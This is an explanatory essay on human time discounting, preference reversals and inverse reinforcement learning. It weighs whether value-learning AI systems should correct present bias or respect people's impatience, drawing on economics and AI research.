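# Inferring human time preferences in value learning, and whether to correct present bias

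## Discounting, preference reversals and inferring values from choices

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that learn what people value from evidence such as their choices, ratings or statements, instead of pursuing a goal that a programmer fixed in advance. Much of that evidence comes from choices spread over time. But people make plans and then break them, so it is unclear whether the plan or the later choice is better evidence of what they want.

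A woman decides in January to move $300 into savings on every monthly payday. By the end of the year, she has moved the money three times and spent it nine times. A budgeting assistant with access to her account has to work out whether she would like help with saving. She may value the savings but have repeatedly failed to stick to her plan, or she may value the things she bought and never have meant to keep the resolution. The bank record is the same in both cases, so the assistant's answer will depend on what its designers assumed about how people weigh rewards that arrive at different times.

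### Three discount functions

A discount function d(t) gives the weight a person puts on a reward t periods away, with d(0) = 1 for an immediate reward.

Exponential discounting sets d(t) = γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Each further period of delay reduces a benefit's value by the same fraction. If γ is 0.97 a year, a benefit next year counts for 97 per cent of the same benefit today, and a benefit forty years away for about 30 per cent. This is the standard form in economics and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize reward. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) points out that γ in reinforcement learning encodes the agent's time preferences, accounts for uncertainty about when the task will end, and makes learning more stable. So γ may be chosen for engineering reasons unrelated to anyone's patience.

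Hyperbolic discounting sets d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where k controls how steep the curve is. A reward's weight falls quickly at first and more slowly later. With k = 1 per day, a reward loses half its weight between today and tomorrow but only about 3 per cent between day 30 and day 31.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting gives the present a weight of 1 and later periods the weights βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The parameter δ represents discounting at a constant rate, and a β below 1 represents present bias, the extra weight given to the present. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, used this form because it has the general shape of the hyperbola but is nearly as easy to work with as the exponential.

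Exponential and hyperbolic discounting can predict different choices between sums of money. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe an agent that takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 per day produces this pattern. Today's $100 counts as 100 and tomorrow's $110 as 55. From a month away, the $100 counts as 100/31, or about 3.23, and the $110 as 110/32, or about 3.44. On day 30, the $100 is available immediately and the agent switches to it, even though only time has passed. Economists call this a preference reversal, and George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who has long studied self-control, notes that scores of experiments have reported it.

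An exponential discounter cannot behave this way, because its choice depends only on whether 1.1 × γ is greater than 1, not on the date.

The numbers above illustrate the shape of the curve but are not realistic, since they make $100 in a month worth about $3 today. Any k above 0.1 per day gives the same reversal, but even at 0.1 the $100 in a month is worth only $25. The quasi-hyperbolic form can produce the reversal with realistic discounting. With β = 0.9 and δ = 0.999 per day, tomorrow's $110 is worth $98.90 today, so the agent takes the $100 now. When both payments are a month away, it prefers to wait the extra day, and it values $100 in thirty days at $87.

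### The gym membership

In the money example, the reversal costs the person ten dollars. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example in which a reversal makes a person abandon a whole plan. The person can buy a gym membership or go home. If they buy it, they can exercise or go home, and if they exercise, they enjoy the benefits. The rewards are −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits and 0 for going home. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so at the start the weights on the three steps are 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

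Evaluated at the start, the plan to buy the membership and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = +1. Going home is worth 0, and buying the membership without using it is worth −1, so the best plan is to buy and exercise.

Once the person has bought the membership, exercise is the immediate step, so its reward of −16 is no longer discounted. Exercising and then enjoying the benefits is now worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, while going home is worth 0. The person now prefers to go home, even though their rewards and discount function haven't changed.

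What the person actually does depends on how they handle this conflict, and Skalse and Abate define three types of agent.

- A **naive** agent does not foresee the change of mind. It makes the best plan from where it stands, takes the first step, and then plans afresh. It buys the membership and goes home without exercising.
- A **sophisticated** agent foresees the change and plans around it. It knows that it would skip the exercise, so it sees that buying would only lose it 1, and it goes home straight away.
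- A **resolute** agent sticks to the first plan. It buys the membership and exercises.

The same values have produced three different records of behaviour. The sophisticated agent's record is especially hard for an observer to interpret, because someone with no interest in the gym would leave the same record.

Sophistication can also look like discipline rather than giving up, even when the agent's present bias is as strong as a naive agent's. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) adapts an example from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin about a task that takes more effort the longer it is delayed. Suppose a report takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday, and any effort due right now feels twice as large as it is. On Thursday the naive agent compares 2 units of perceived effort now with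 1.5 on Friday, and waits. On Friday it compares 3 with 2.25 and waits again, so it writes the report on Saturday, when it takes 2.25 units. The sophisticated agent sees on Thursday that it would also put the work off on Friday. Its real choice is therefore between 2 now and 2.25 on Saturday, so it writes the report on Thursday.

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) asked when a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will stick to it, and proved that this happens only if they discount at a constant rate. This means that only exponential discounting is time-consistent. Strotz used the calculus of variations, but a simpler argument shows why. Seen from today, the trade-off between day t and day t + 1 depends on the ratio d(t + 1)/d(t). When day t arrives, the same trade-off depends on d(1)/d(0), which equals d(1). If the person is never to change their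 mind, these ratios must be equal for every t. That means d(t + 1) = d(1) × d(t), and the functions that satisfy this are the powers γ^t, with γ = d(1).

In the gym example, no exponential discounter buys a membership and then skips the exercise. An exponential discounter buys the membership only if γ is above about 0.59, and any with γ above about 0.53 will exercise once they have it.

The theorem has two limits. It covers discounting by distance from the present, and a preference for a particular calendar date causes no inconsistency. In Strotz's example, he might value champagne more on September 26 because it is his birthday, which is as good a reason in March as it is in September. The theorem also concerns only consistency. A person who counts next year's well-being at half of this year's, and the year after at a quarter, will never reverse a preference but may still be treating themselves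 badly.

Strotz also described what people do once they notice the problem. They may settle for the best plan that they will actually follow, as the sophisticated agent does. Or they may bind themselves in advance, which achieves the resolute agent's result without requiring the same willpower. Strotz had his own academic salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest. Laibson counts pensions, houses and other illiquid assets as ways of binding oneself, and reports that they made up more than two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held at the end of 1994. People have other reasons to own houses, so the figure shows how many opportunities people have to bind themselves rather than how many people want to.

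### Working backwards from choices to values

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns each outcome a numerical value, and works out how to behave. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from recorded behaviour and infers the reward function. The analyst first specifies the states a person can be in, the actions available in each, and what those actions lead to. The algorithm then passes a candidate reward function to a planner, a model of how people turn values into actions, which predicts how someone with those values would behave. The algorithm compares this prediction with the recorded behaviour, adjusts the reward function to improve the match, and repeats. Several reward functions will usually fit the same record, so the analyst needs further assumptions to choose among them.

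*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists have been doing nearly the same thing as inverse reinforcement learning since the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

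If the aim is to imitate a skilled driver, any reward function that yields good driving will do, whether or not it is the true one. But Skalse and Abate stress that finding the true one matters a great deal when the aim is to learn what a person wants, and then the planner has to be right. Most IRL research assumes that the planner discounts exponentially, and Rawat and Rust note that analysts often treat the discount factor as known in advance. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), who have recommendation systems and personal AI assistants in mind, set it to 1 for simplicity in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, so delay makes no difference.

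People make mistakes, so nearly all planners allow for error. They usually do this by assuming noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which a person is more likely to choose a better action than a worse one. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(αQ), where Q is the total value of taking that action and carrying on from there, and α measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At α = 0 the person chooses at random, and as α grows their choices approach perfection. Developers use the same formula when they train language models on human feedback. As Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers assume that the larger the gap in quality, the more likely a rater is to pick the better answer.

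This formula allows for random errors but not systematic ones. With two options, the log odds of choosing one over the other equal α times the difference in their values, so if a person picks one option more than half the time, that option must have the higher value, whatever α is. The woman with the savings plan spent the money nine times out of twelve. An assistant that treats her paydays as twelve noisy choices of the same kind will infer that she prefers spending, and another hundred lapses at the same rate would strengthen that inference.

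The gym example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the person is naive and noisy, with α = 1. At the door, buying a membership looks better than going home by 1, so they buy about 73 per cent of the time. Inside, going home looks better than exercising by 1, so they leave without exercising about 73 per cent of the time. Now suppose an algorithm has unlimited records of this behaviour and assumes noisy rationality with no discounting. It correctly takes α to be 1 and going home to be worth 0. From the choices inside, it will infer that exercise and its benefits are together worth −1, when their true total is −16 + 30 = +14. From the choices at the door, it will infer that buying a membership is worth +1, when its true value is −1.

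Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value. Their inference algorithm uses a planner that can discount hyperbolically, so it can explain a lapse as temptation. Rawat and Rust find relatively little research on inferring the rewards of people who are not fully rational.

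Even if a better planner lets an algorithm recover the gym-goer's rewards and discount function exactly, somebody still has to decide what an assistant should do when the person is inside the gym and wants to go home. The person should stay and exercise according to their discounting at the door, but should leave according to the same discounting a moment later. With no discounting, they should stay by a wide margin. The rewards are the same in each case, and more data about the person's behaviour would not determine which standpoint the assistant ought to take.

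### Three things called impatience

So far, the same person has borne the burden and received the benefit, but "impatience" covers more than such cases. In *Time discounting and time preference*, a review of the experimental research, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) stress that time preference must be distinguished from the many other considerations that affect choices over time. A person may turn down a later reward because they doubt that it will come, or because they expect to be richer by then. Even with those reasons set aside, "impatience" covers three attitudes that call for different arguments.

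The gym example shows present bias within one's own life. This bias shows up as preference reversals, and people who give in to it often regret it later. Of the three attitudes, it is the easiest to call a mistake because it conflicts with the person's own plans.

Steady discounting of one's own future produces no preference reversals. A thirty-year-old who values their well-being at seventy at 30 per cent of their well-being now may hold that view and act on it for decades. Calling this an error therefore requires a reason other than inconsistency. One possible reason is temporal neutrality, the view that when a benefit occurs does not affect how much it matters.

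Caring less about other people who live later is a different kind of attitude, because the people made worse off are not the ones who choose, so no later self of the chooser can object. This attitude may not even be about time. A person who cares little about their descendants in the year 2300 may care just as little about living strangers, in which case they are discounting for social distance rather than time.

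A single choice can reflect several kinds of discounting. When a fifty-year-old votes against a tax for sea defences whose benefits would come over the next century, they might be doing so because the tax is due this month, because they put a low weight on their own old age, or because most of the people the defences would protect are strangers not yet born. Laibson took β and δ from a 1968 model by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, which described how each generation weighs its descendants, and applied them to the conflict between a person's present and future selves. The same β can therefore represent either weakness of will or limited altruism.

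If a person's preferences shift with the date, Strotz wrote, then "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and it is no longer clear whose wishes count as the consumer's. He noted that Arthur Pigou saw short-sightedness as a reason for the state to intervene, and that Frank Ramsey wanted all dates weighted equally. Strotz thought the ethical questions "basically unanswered if not unanswerable", but he tentatively suggested trusting people's decisions about future years as long as none of those years was close.

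The designers of a value-learning system must decide how it treats human time preferences, because the system will act on some discount function whether or not anyone chose it carefully. They have four options. The system can treat present bias as an error and infer what the person would choose without it. It can respect people's impatience, on the ground that each person should decide how much to care about the future. It can discount the future only as much as people would endorse after reflection. Or it can give people who live later the same weight as people alive now, whatever anyone prefers.

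## The case for treating present bias as an error to remove

People often regard their own choices as mistakes. A daily smoker wishes to quit, and a woman who spends the money she meant to save on most paydays may resolve to save again next January. An assistant that takes such choices at face value will misunderstand the people who make them. Proponents of correcting present bias therefore want a value-learning system to infer what people would have chosen without giving extra weight to the present.

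The argument for removing present bias applies only to β, the parameter that represents that bias. Steady discounting doesn't lead people to break their plans, so the argument gives them no reason to change it.

A system that treats a lapse as a preference can also make the lapse worse. Evans and colleagues note that social networking sites use people's past behaviour to select stories and advertisements for them. If someone who wants to sleep keeps watching videos past midnight, a site that infers a taste for late-night videos will offer more of them when they are hardest to refuse.

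Regret alone is weaker evidence than it looks, though. *Dynamic Consistency and Regret* (2016) argues that even people who never break a plan will usually wish later that they had saved more. For example, a thirty-year-old who always keeps to her plans might value her well-being at seventy at 30 per cent of her well-being now. She would then give up a unit of well-being at seventy for just over 0.3 of a unit now. At seventy, she will think this was a terrible trade unless she cares more than three times as much about her well-being at thirty as about her current well-being.

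There is a stronger case that the smoker made a mistake, because he objected beforehand as well. So did the gym-goer who bought a membership intending to use it. People also act on such objections, and some even pay to restrict their later choices, although economists disagree about how many do so and why.

### The long-run criterion

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives an example of a delay that almost everyone would reject in advance. Suppose you must do either seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 or eight hours on April 15. Asked on February 1, virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but when April 1 arrives, most people would put the work off. Present bias explains the switch if we model it as a factor β, less than 1, that multiplies all future costs. On April 1, seven hours today feels like 7 and eight hours in two weeks feels like 8β, so anyone with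 a β below 7/8 will delay. In February, both options are in the future, so β multiplies both and doesn't affect the choice.

O'Donoghue and Rabin propose what they call the long-run perspective to decide which preference should count. They add a hypothetical period 0, before anything has happened, in which the person has no decision to make and weighs all later periods equally. One course of action is better for the person than another if the person would prefer it in period 0. In *Present Bias* (2015), they describe the same idea as judging people's welfare with β set to 1.

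O'Donoghue and Rabin argue partly from how often the person prefers each plan. Other economists had suggested a Pareto criterion, on which one plan is better than another only if the person would agree at every moment. O'Donoghue and Rabin think this is too strong, because it often fails to rank two plans even when the person would much prefer one at almost every moment and the other at only one. In the April example, the person wants to do the seven hours when considering the choice on any day from February 1 to March 31, and wants to wait only when considering it on April 1.

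Counting days isn't very convincing by itself, because there will always be more days without a particular temptation than with it, and the person on April 1 is the one who has to do the work. The argument is much stronger when a temptation keeps coming back.

Suppose a snack gives 1 unit of pleasure immediately and 1.5 units of discomfort later, and β is 0.5. Today's snack looks worth having, at 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, but each future snack looks like a bad idea, at 0.5 × (1 − 1.5) = −0.25. If the person had to choose between snacking every day and never snacking, over three or more days including today, they would choose never to snack, because the gain of 0.25 today is smaller than the total loss of at least 0.5 on later days. So even with the snack in front of them, they would accept a rule against snacking if it also covered future days.

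O'Donoghue and Rabin report that the Pareto and long-run criteria often give the same answer. Partly for this reason, they expect economists to settle on long-run utility as the best single criterion, though they say economists have not yet agreed on one. The formula for β can't decide the question, because someone could read a β below 1 as proper enjoyment of the present and treat the plans as the mistake. Critics also deny that people have an inner rational self whose wishes the long-run criterion describes.

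There is a separate reason to doubt that short-term impatience expresses a settled view about the future. In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a man called Johnny who cares 1 per cent more about his well-being today than tomorrow. If he discounted at that rate consistently, he would give his well-being a year from now a weight of 0.99^365, or 0.026, which is about one-fortieth of the weight he gives today. Nobody is that impatient, so Johnny must be treating today as special. A system that generalized from his daily choices would badly misjudge how much he cares about next year, though this doesn't prove that he is making a mistake.

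A slight bias can also do a lot of damage. Suppose the cost of a chore grows by 10 per cent a day and β is 0.9. Doing the chore today costs 1, while doing it tomorrow feels like 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, so a naive person waits, and makes the same choice each day after that. After thirty days the chore costs more than seventeen times as much, although waiting never looked more than 1 per cent better than doing it that day. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that when costs are immediate, a naive person can suffer severe losses however small the bias.

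A sophisticated person with the same bias would put the chore off by a day at most, because they know that a longer delay would do too much harm. But foresight can make things worse. If a bottle of wine gets 10 per cent better each year for thirty years, a sophisticated person knows that they would open it in year 29, because they would then value wine now at 1 and wine a year later at only 0.99. So in year 28 their choice is between opening it then and opening it in year 29, and they would open it then for the same reason. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so they open the bottle immediately. A naive person, who expects to hold out to the end, waits until year 29. Understanding one's own bias is therefore not always enough, and both people could benefit from outside help.

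### Inferring values from someone who gives in to temptation

A system can only help in this way if it can tell what the person wanted. Evans and colleagues designed their algorithm to work this out, and their slides on the same work list helping "humans overcome biases" as one aim of such systems. The algorithm combines a model of how a possibly biased person plans with a procedure for running that model in reverse to infer what the person wanted.

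The planning model starts from the softmax rule, also called the noisy-rationality formula. The better an action and its expected consequences, the more likely the agent is to take it. To allow for impatience, the model weights utility d steps ahead by 1/(1 + kd).

To work out what will follow an action, the agent must predict its own later choices, and naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they do this. A naive agent predicts its next choice using a delay of d + 1, so it assumes it will weigh the options then as they look now. A sophisticated agent resets the delay to 0, because the choice will be immediate by then. Both kinds of agent actually choose with a delay of 0, so only the sophisticated agent predicts its own choices correctly.

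An agent with k = 1 is walking to lunch. At the start, a donut shop is four steps away and a vegetarian cafe is six. The donuts are worth 10, so at that distance they count as 10/5 = 2, and the cafe counts as a seventh of its value. The short route to the cafe passes the donut shop. Near the shop, the donuts are one step away and count as 10/2 = 5, while the cafe is three steps away and counts as a quarter of its value.

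| Value of the cafe | Cafe seen from the start (donuts: 2) | Cafe seen from near the shop (donuts: 5) | What a naive agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.71 | 3 | Sets out for donuts |
| 16 | 2.29 | 4 | Sets out for the cafe, stops for donuts |
| 22 | 3.14 | 5.5 | Reaches the cafe |

The agent sets out for the cafe only if the cafe is worth more than 14, and stops for donuts only if the cafe is worth less than 20. So if we see a naive agent with this k do both, we know the cafe is worth between 14 and 20 to it. We can infer that the agent valued the cafe more than the donuts, even though it ate the donuts.

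In practice, k is unknown, and so is whether the agent is naive. The algorithm therefore considers a large number of possible agents with different utilities, beliefs about which restaurants are open, values of k and levels of noise. They also differ in whether they discount at all and, if so, whether they are naive or sophisticated. For each possible agent, the algorithm calculates the probability that the agent would have taken the observed path and multiplies it by the agent's prior probability. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayesian inference over all the unknowns jointly, so it captures how they depend on each other. For example, a high utility for the cafe fits the path only if k is also high.

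A simplified model of the walk, with one choice at the start and one near the shop, shows why a biased agent can be the better explanation. An agent that doesn't discount will prefer the same restaurant both times. If it chooses the cafe with probability p each time, it will head for the cafe and then switch to donuts with probability p(1 − p), which is at most a quarter. A naive agent with k = 1, little noise and a cafe worth 16 will follow that pattern almost every time.

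But the naive explanation works only if the cafe's value is in a narrow range, between 14 and 20. If the prior is uniform between 0 and 30, that range has only a fifth of the probability. The range is narrower still for a sophisticated agent that avoids the shop by taking a longer route. If the detour puts the cafe eight steps away, the agent will take the detour only if the cafe is worth between 18 and 20. Below 18 it goes for donuts, and above 20 it can safely walk past the shop.

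The slides apply the same method to procrastination. Someone promises to comment on a friend's paper, which would take a day of tedious work, and then does nothing for the remaining seven days. A model without time inconsistency infers that they care little about helping and that their choices are very noisy, because someone who cared so little would have no reason to promise. A model that allows for discounting can attribute some of the delay to discounting, so it infers that they value helping more, though still fairly little.

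Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise call the usual assumption that people choose almost optimally "a big limitation", but they model a different kind of error, in which people start out making mistakes and improve with experience. That may describe a driver in an unfamiliar city, but it doesn't fit a smoker who has failed to quit for twenty years.

Recent work with human data treats short-sightedness much as Evans and colleagues do. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 52 people in a simulated road-crossing task and 47 in a driving game. Their algorithm assumes that a person's rewards stay the same while the number of steps they plan ahead varies with the situation. It correctly predicted 65 per cent of actions in the road-crossing task and 72 per cent in the driving game, compared with 55 and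 63 per cent for a standard algorithm that assumes unlimited foresight.

These gains are real but limited to prediction. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that different combinations of rewards and planning can produce the same behaviour, and other researchers have proved limits on what can be inferred from behaviour alone. An algorithm could therefore predict people well while wrongly attributing their short-sightedness to their planning instead of their values.

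### Do human judges agree with the algorithm?

Evans and colleagues tested their model by comparing its inferences with those of people who saw the same behaviour. They reasoned that people are good at inferring each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw two episodes suggesting that an agent liked the cafe best, and they knew that the agent had accurate information about the restaurants. They then saw the agent either stop at the donut shop on the way to the cafe or take a longer route that avoided the shop, and rated four explanations. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation when the agent stopped at the shop and to avoiding temptation when it took the longer route, ahead of explanations such as wanting variety or liking a long walk.

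This shows that people find temptation a natural explanation once they know what the agent prefers. A value-learning system usually has to find out what the person prefers, so the second experiment is closer to its problem. In that experiment, people saw no earlier episodes and did not know whether the agent was well informed. They wrote their own explanations, 31 for the donut stop and 40 for the detour. They gave false beliefs and plain preferences as explanations more often than time inconsistency, suggesting for example that the agent didn't know about a nearer donut shop or simply liked this one better. The model ranked the explanations similarly, because temptation fits the paths only within a narrow range of values.

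That result supports the algorithm, but it is also a reason not to see self-control problems everywhere. O'Donoghue and Rabin raise a similar worry about their own field in *Present Bias*, where they argue that differences in how much people smoke are far more likely to come from differences in taste, prices and peer pressure than from differences in present bias.

The third experiment tested the most important claim for value learning, that someone can prefer what they choose less often. Fifty people saw the agent choose donuts in two episodes and the cafe in one, after a detour. The model gave a 0.59 probability that the agent preferred the cafe, and 54 per cent of the subjects agreed. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts.

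This is a weak check, because 54 per cent of 50 people is 27, only two more than half. Evans and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of plus or minus 7 points, but with 50 people 7 points is about one standard error. The 95 per cent interval should be about plus or minus 14 points, or from 40 to 68 per cent, so the result is consistent with an even split. The two figures also measure different things, since 0.59 is one model's confidence and 54 per cent is a share of people. The 0.59 would be higher if the model's prior gave less probability to very noisy choices.

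Even a much larger majority would show only that the algorithm's inferences match people's ordinary ideas about temptation. The agent in these experiments was a drawing on a grid, so it had no real preferences against which to check the inferences. Evans and colleagues recognized this problem and listed finding an alternative to human guesses as a priority for further work.

### Removing present bias or removing all discounting

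The long-run criterion and the algorithm make different corrections. The criterion sets β to 1 and leaves δ, the person's steady discounting, unchanged. Evans and colleagues' algorithm infers what they call "undiscounted preferences", under which a reward has the same value however far away it is.

The long-run criterion and undiscounted utilities differ little over a walk to lunch, but they can differ greatly over a lifetime. Suppose a thirty-year-old gives her well-being at seventy a weight of 30 per cent, and she can have 1 unit of well-being now or 2 units at seventy. The later benefit counts as 0.6, so she takes the 1 unit now. The long-run criterion accepts that choice because there is no present bias to remove. An assistant that acted on undiscounted utilities would compare 2 with 1 and tell her to save.

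She has no broken plan for the assistant to defend, so it would need an argument for temporal neutrality instead.

The mathematics makes it easy to confuse removing present bias with removing all discounting. Hyperbolic discounting with a single parameter k has no separate term for present bias, so the only way to remove the bias is to set k to 0, which also removes all discounting. The quasi-hyperbolic form does separate the two, but in *Doing It Now or Later* O'Donoghue and Rabin set δ to 1 for simplicity, so removing present bias there also removes all discounting.

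A designer who wants only the smaller correction needs evidence about both β and δ. O'Donoghue and Rabin explain in *Present Bias* that choices between now and later mostly reflect β, while choices between two later dates mostly reflect δ. In household finance, credit-card borrowing for current spending is evidence about β, and saving for retirement is evidence about δ. A budgeting assistant could see both in the same accounts.

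### Acting to make people more patient

A system that infers someone is present-biased may be able to counteract the bias. One line of research studies how to do this by changing the person's surroundings. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) considers a planner who removes distracting tasks or adds shortcuts so that a present-biased person will finish a series of important tasks.

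Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, imagine a self-driving car whose passenger has asked for help with eating healthily. If the car takes the shortest route to the vegan restaurant, the passenger will take the wheel near the donut shop, so the car detours around the shop.

The passenger can override the car at any time, but doing so takes effort, so they will do it only if the expected gain outweighs that effort. With the numbers from the lunch example and a cafe worth 16, the short route looks worth 16/7, or 2.29, to the passenger at the start, and the eight-step detour looks worth 16/9, or 1.78. They will accept the detour if the effort of taking the wheel outweighs the difference of 0.51. The position is fairly easy to defend here, since the passenger asked for the help and can still refuse it.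 Çelikok and colleagues tested the approach on simulated people.

Other systems try to change how the person weighs the future. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) discusses systems like a health app that encourages people to do their physical therapy. The app might remind someone that the exercises will let them return to a favourite sport.

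In their simulations, a person moves through a small network of states until they reach either a goal, such as doing the therapy, or a distractor, such as watching television. The goal gives the person a reward of 1. The distractor gives less but may be closer, and each step carries a small negative reward. The person discounts hyperbolically, and at each step the AI can intervene to lower the person's k for that step only. The AI gains 1 point if the person reaches the goal and loses 1 if they end up at the distractor. It also loses a fraction of a point for each intervention, 0.1 in the main text and 0.2 in the appendix.

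The AI has to predict when the person will need help. It can miss an intervention the person needed, or intervene when they would have reached the goal anyway. Moore and colleagues rank the missed intervention as more harmful, because the person then fails to reach the goal, while a needless one only annoys them.

They then look for a simpler way to predict the person, because planning with hyperbolic discounting takes a lot of computation and standard reinforcement learning methods don't work with it. An exponential rate would be much easier to use, if it never led the AI to miss a necessary intervention. They propose the rate γ_safe = 1/(1 + k).

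Suppose the distractor is one step away and the goal is two steps away. In this set-up a reward one step away counts in full, so the person gives the goal a weight of 1/(1 + k), and γ_safe gives it the same weight. This is the steepest part of the person's discount curve. Further out, the person's curve flattens, while the exponential curve keeps falling by the same proportion at each step. The AI therefore treats the person as if they always discounted at their steepest rate, so it predicts every lapse that would happen and some that wouldn't.

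With k = 1, γ_safe is 0.5. If the goal is three steps away, the person gives it a weight of 1/3, but the AI predicts 1/4. If a distractor worth 0.3 is one step away, the person would pass it by, but the AI predicts that they will stop and sends a needless reminder. An older method sets the rate at exp(−k), about 0.37 here, which would give the goal a weight of only 0.14 and lead to more needless reminders.

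Moore and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that γ_safe never misses a necessary intervention. They assume that the person chooses without random error, that the results of the person's actions are certain, and that the steps involve no burden. They also assume that the AI plans as if each intervention removed the person's discounting completely.

Moore and colleagues dropped most of these assumptions in their simulations, which covered 1,000 random environments with five runs in each. The AI had to learn how the person's actions led from one state to another. An AI that used γ_safe did better than one that had the person's true k and modelled them as a hyperbolic discounter. The hyperbolic model predicted the person's values more accurately, but small errors in what the AI had learned about the environment made it miss more of the interventions that mattered. When given a correct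 description of the environment, the hyperbolic AI did as well as one that had complete information about the person.

The scoring probably explains part of this result. A missed intervention can turn a gain of 1 point into a loss of 1, a difference of 2 points, while a needless one loses 0.1. Because the first error can lose twenty times as many points as the second, an AI that is unsure of its surroundings does well to assume the person is very impatient. An AI that always intervened still scored poorly.

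The scoring also treats impatience as an error. The simulated person gets a positive reward from the distractor, yet the AI loses a point whenever they choose it. If that choice expressed what the person valued, the AI would do nothing wrong by staying silent, and the serious error would be to talk them out of it. The rate 1/(1 + k) would no longer be safe, because it makes the AI intervene more often than it needs to.

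The usual defence of correcting present bias, that it protects a person's earlier plan, doesn't apply here either. Moore and colleagues say they left preference reversals out of their model. Their simulated person prefers the nearer reward of television and takes it, without ever having planned to do the therapy. A real patient who installed a therapy app would have such a plan, and it would do much to justify the reminders. But the AI in the simulations would behave the same way without it.

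Some tests of language models make a similar assumption. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a scoring guide for replies to users who are choosing between something enjoyable now and something "clearly better" in the long term, and who show no preference. A reply that clearly recommends the long-term option scores 0, or "fully aligned", and one that enthusiastically recommends the immediate pleasure scores 100, or "fully misaligned". A reply that presents both sides and leaves the choice to the user scores 50. These scores are reasonable if the long-term option is clearly better, as the guide stipulates, but with a real user the assistant would have to judge whether it is.

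## The case for respecting impatience as it is

An assistant that steers people towards the long-term option has to decide how much their future should count. Some economists and philosophers think each person should decide that for themselves. On their view, someone who chooses less now over more later has made a trade-off, and anyone who calls it a mistake has to explain what went wrong.

### Consumer sovereignty over time

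Consumer sovereignty is the principle that people's own preferences, rather than an expert's idea of their needs, determine what is better for them. Economists were slow to extend it to impatience, as Robinson (1990) recounts in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis*. John Stuart Mill thought people were generally the best judges of their own interests but made an exception for time preferences. In 1920 Arthur Pigou called the preference for present enjoyment "wholly irrational". During the 1930s and 1940s, most English-speaking economists switched from measuring welfare by needs to measuring it by whether people got what they preferred, which left little reason to treat impatience differently. In 1963 Stephen Marglin rejected Pigou's view as "authoritarian" and argued that democratic principles required public policy to rely on individuals' own time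 preferences.

Marglin was writing about public investment, but his principle applies just as well to a personal assistant. Whether governments should take their discount rates from markets is a separate dispute. Marglin and Otto Eckstein, who held a similar view, thought people would want a lower discount rate for public projects than they use in private purchases. A system built on their view would therefore have to ask people what they want as well as observe what they buy.

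Robinson also reports the philosopher John Broome's objection that liberal principles protect a person's act of deciding, but don't imply that whatever the person would have chosen is best for them. So if someone else is going to decide anyway, they should go by the person's interests. Suppose the budgeting assistant asks the woman from the savings example whether to move $300, and she says no. Consumer sovereignty clearly supports her refusal. But if the assistant leaves the money where it is without asking, because it predicts that she would say no, she has made no decision for it to respect. Its designers would then have to argue that her predicted choice is a good guide to her interests, which is much more contestable.

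Robinson calls the appeal to liberty "obviously irrelevant" when the effects fall mostly on future generations, so the case for respecting impatience is strongest where people bear the consequences themselves.

### Looking for the patient self

Many behavioural economists accept consumer sovereignty but still want to correct present bias. They say that removing a person's errors respects what that person really prefers. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that there is usually no such underlying preference to find.

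In one field experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, picked unhealthy snacks such as Mars bars more often than those who chose just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. This pattern looks irrational, because hunger today is a poor reason to want a Mars bar next week, but it doesn't show whether the healthy or the unhealthy choice was the mistake.

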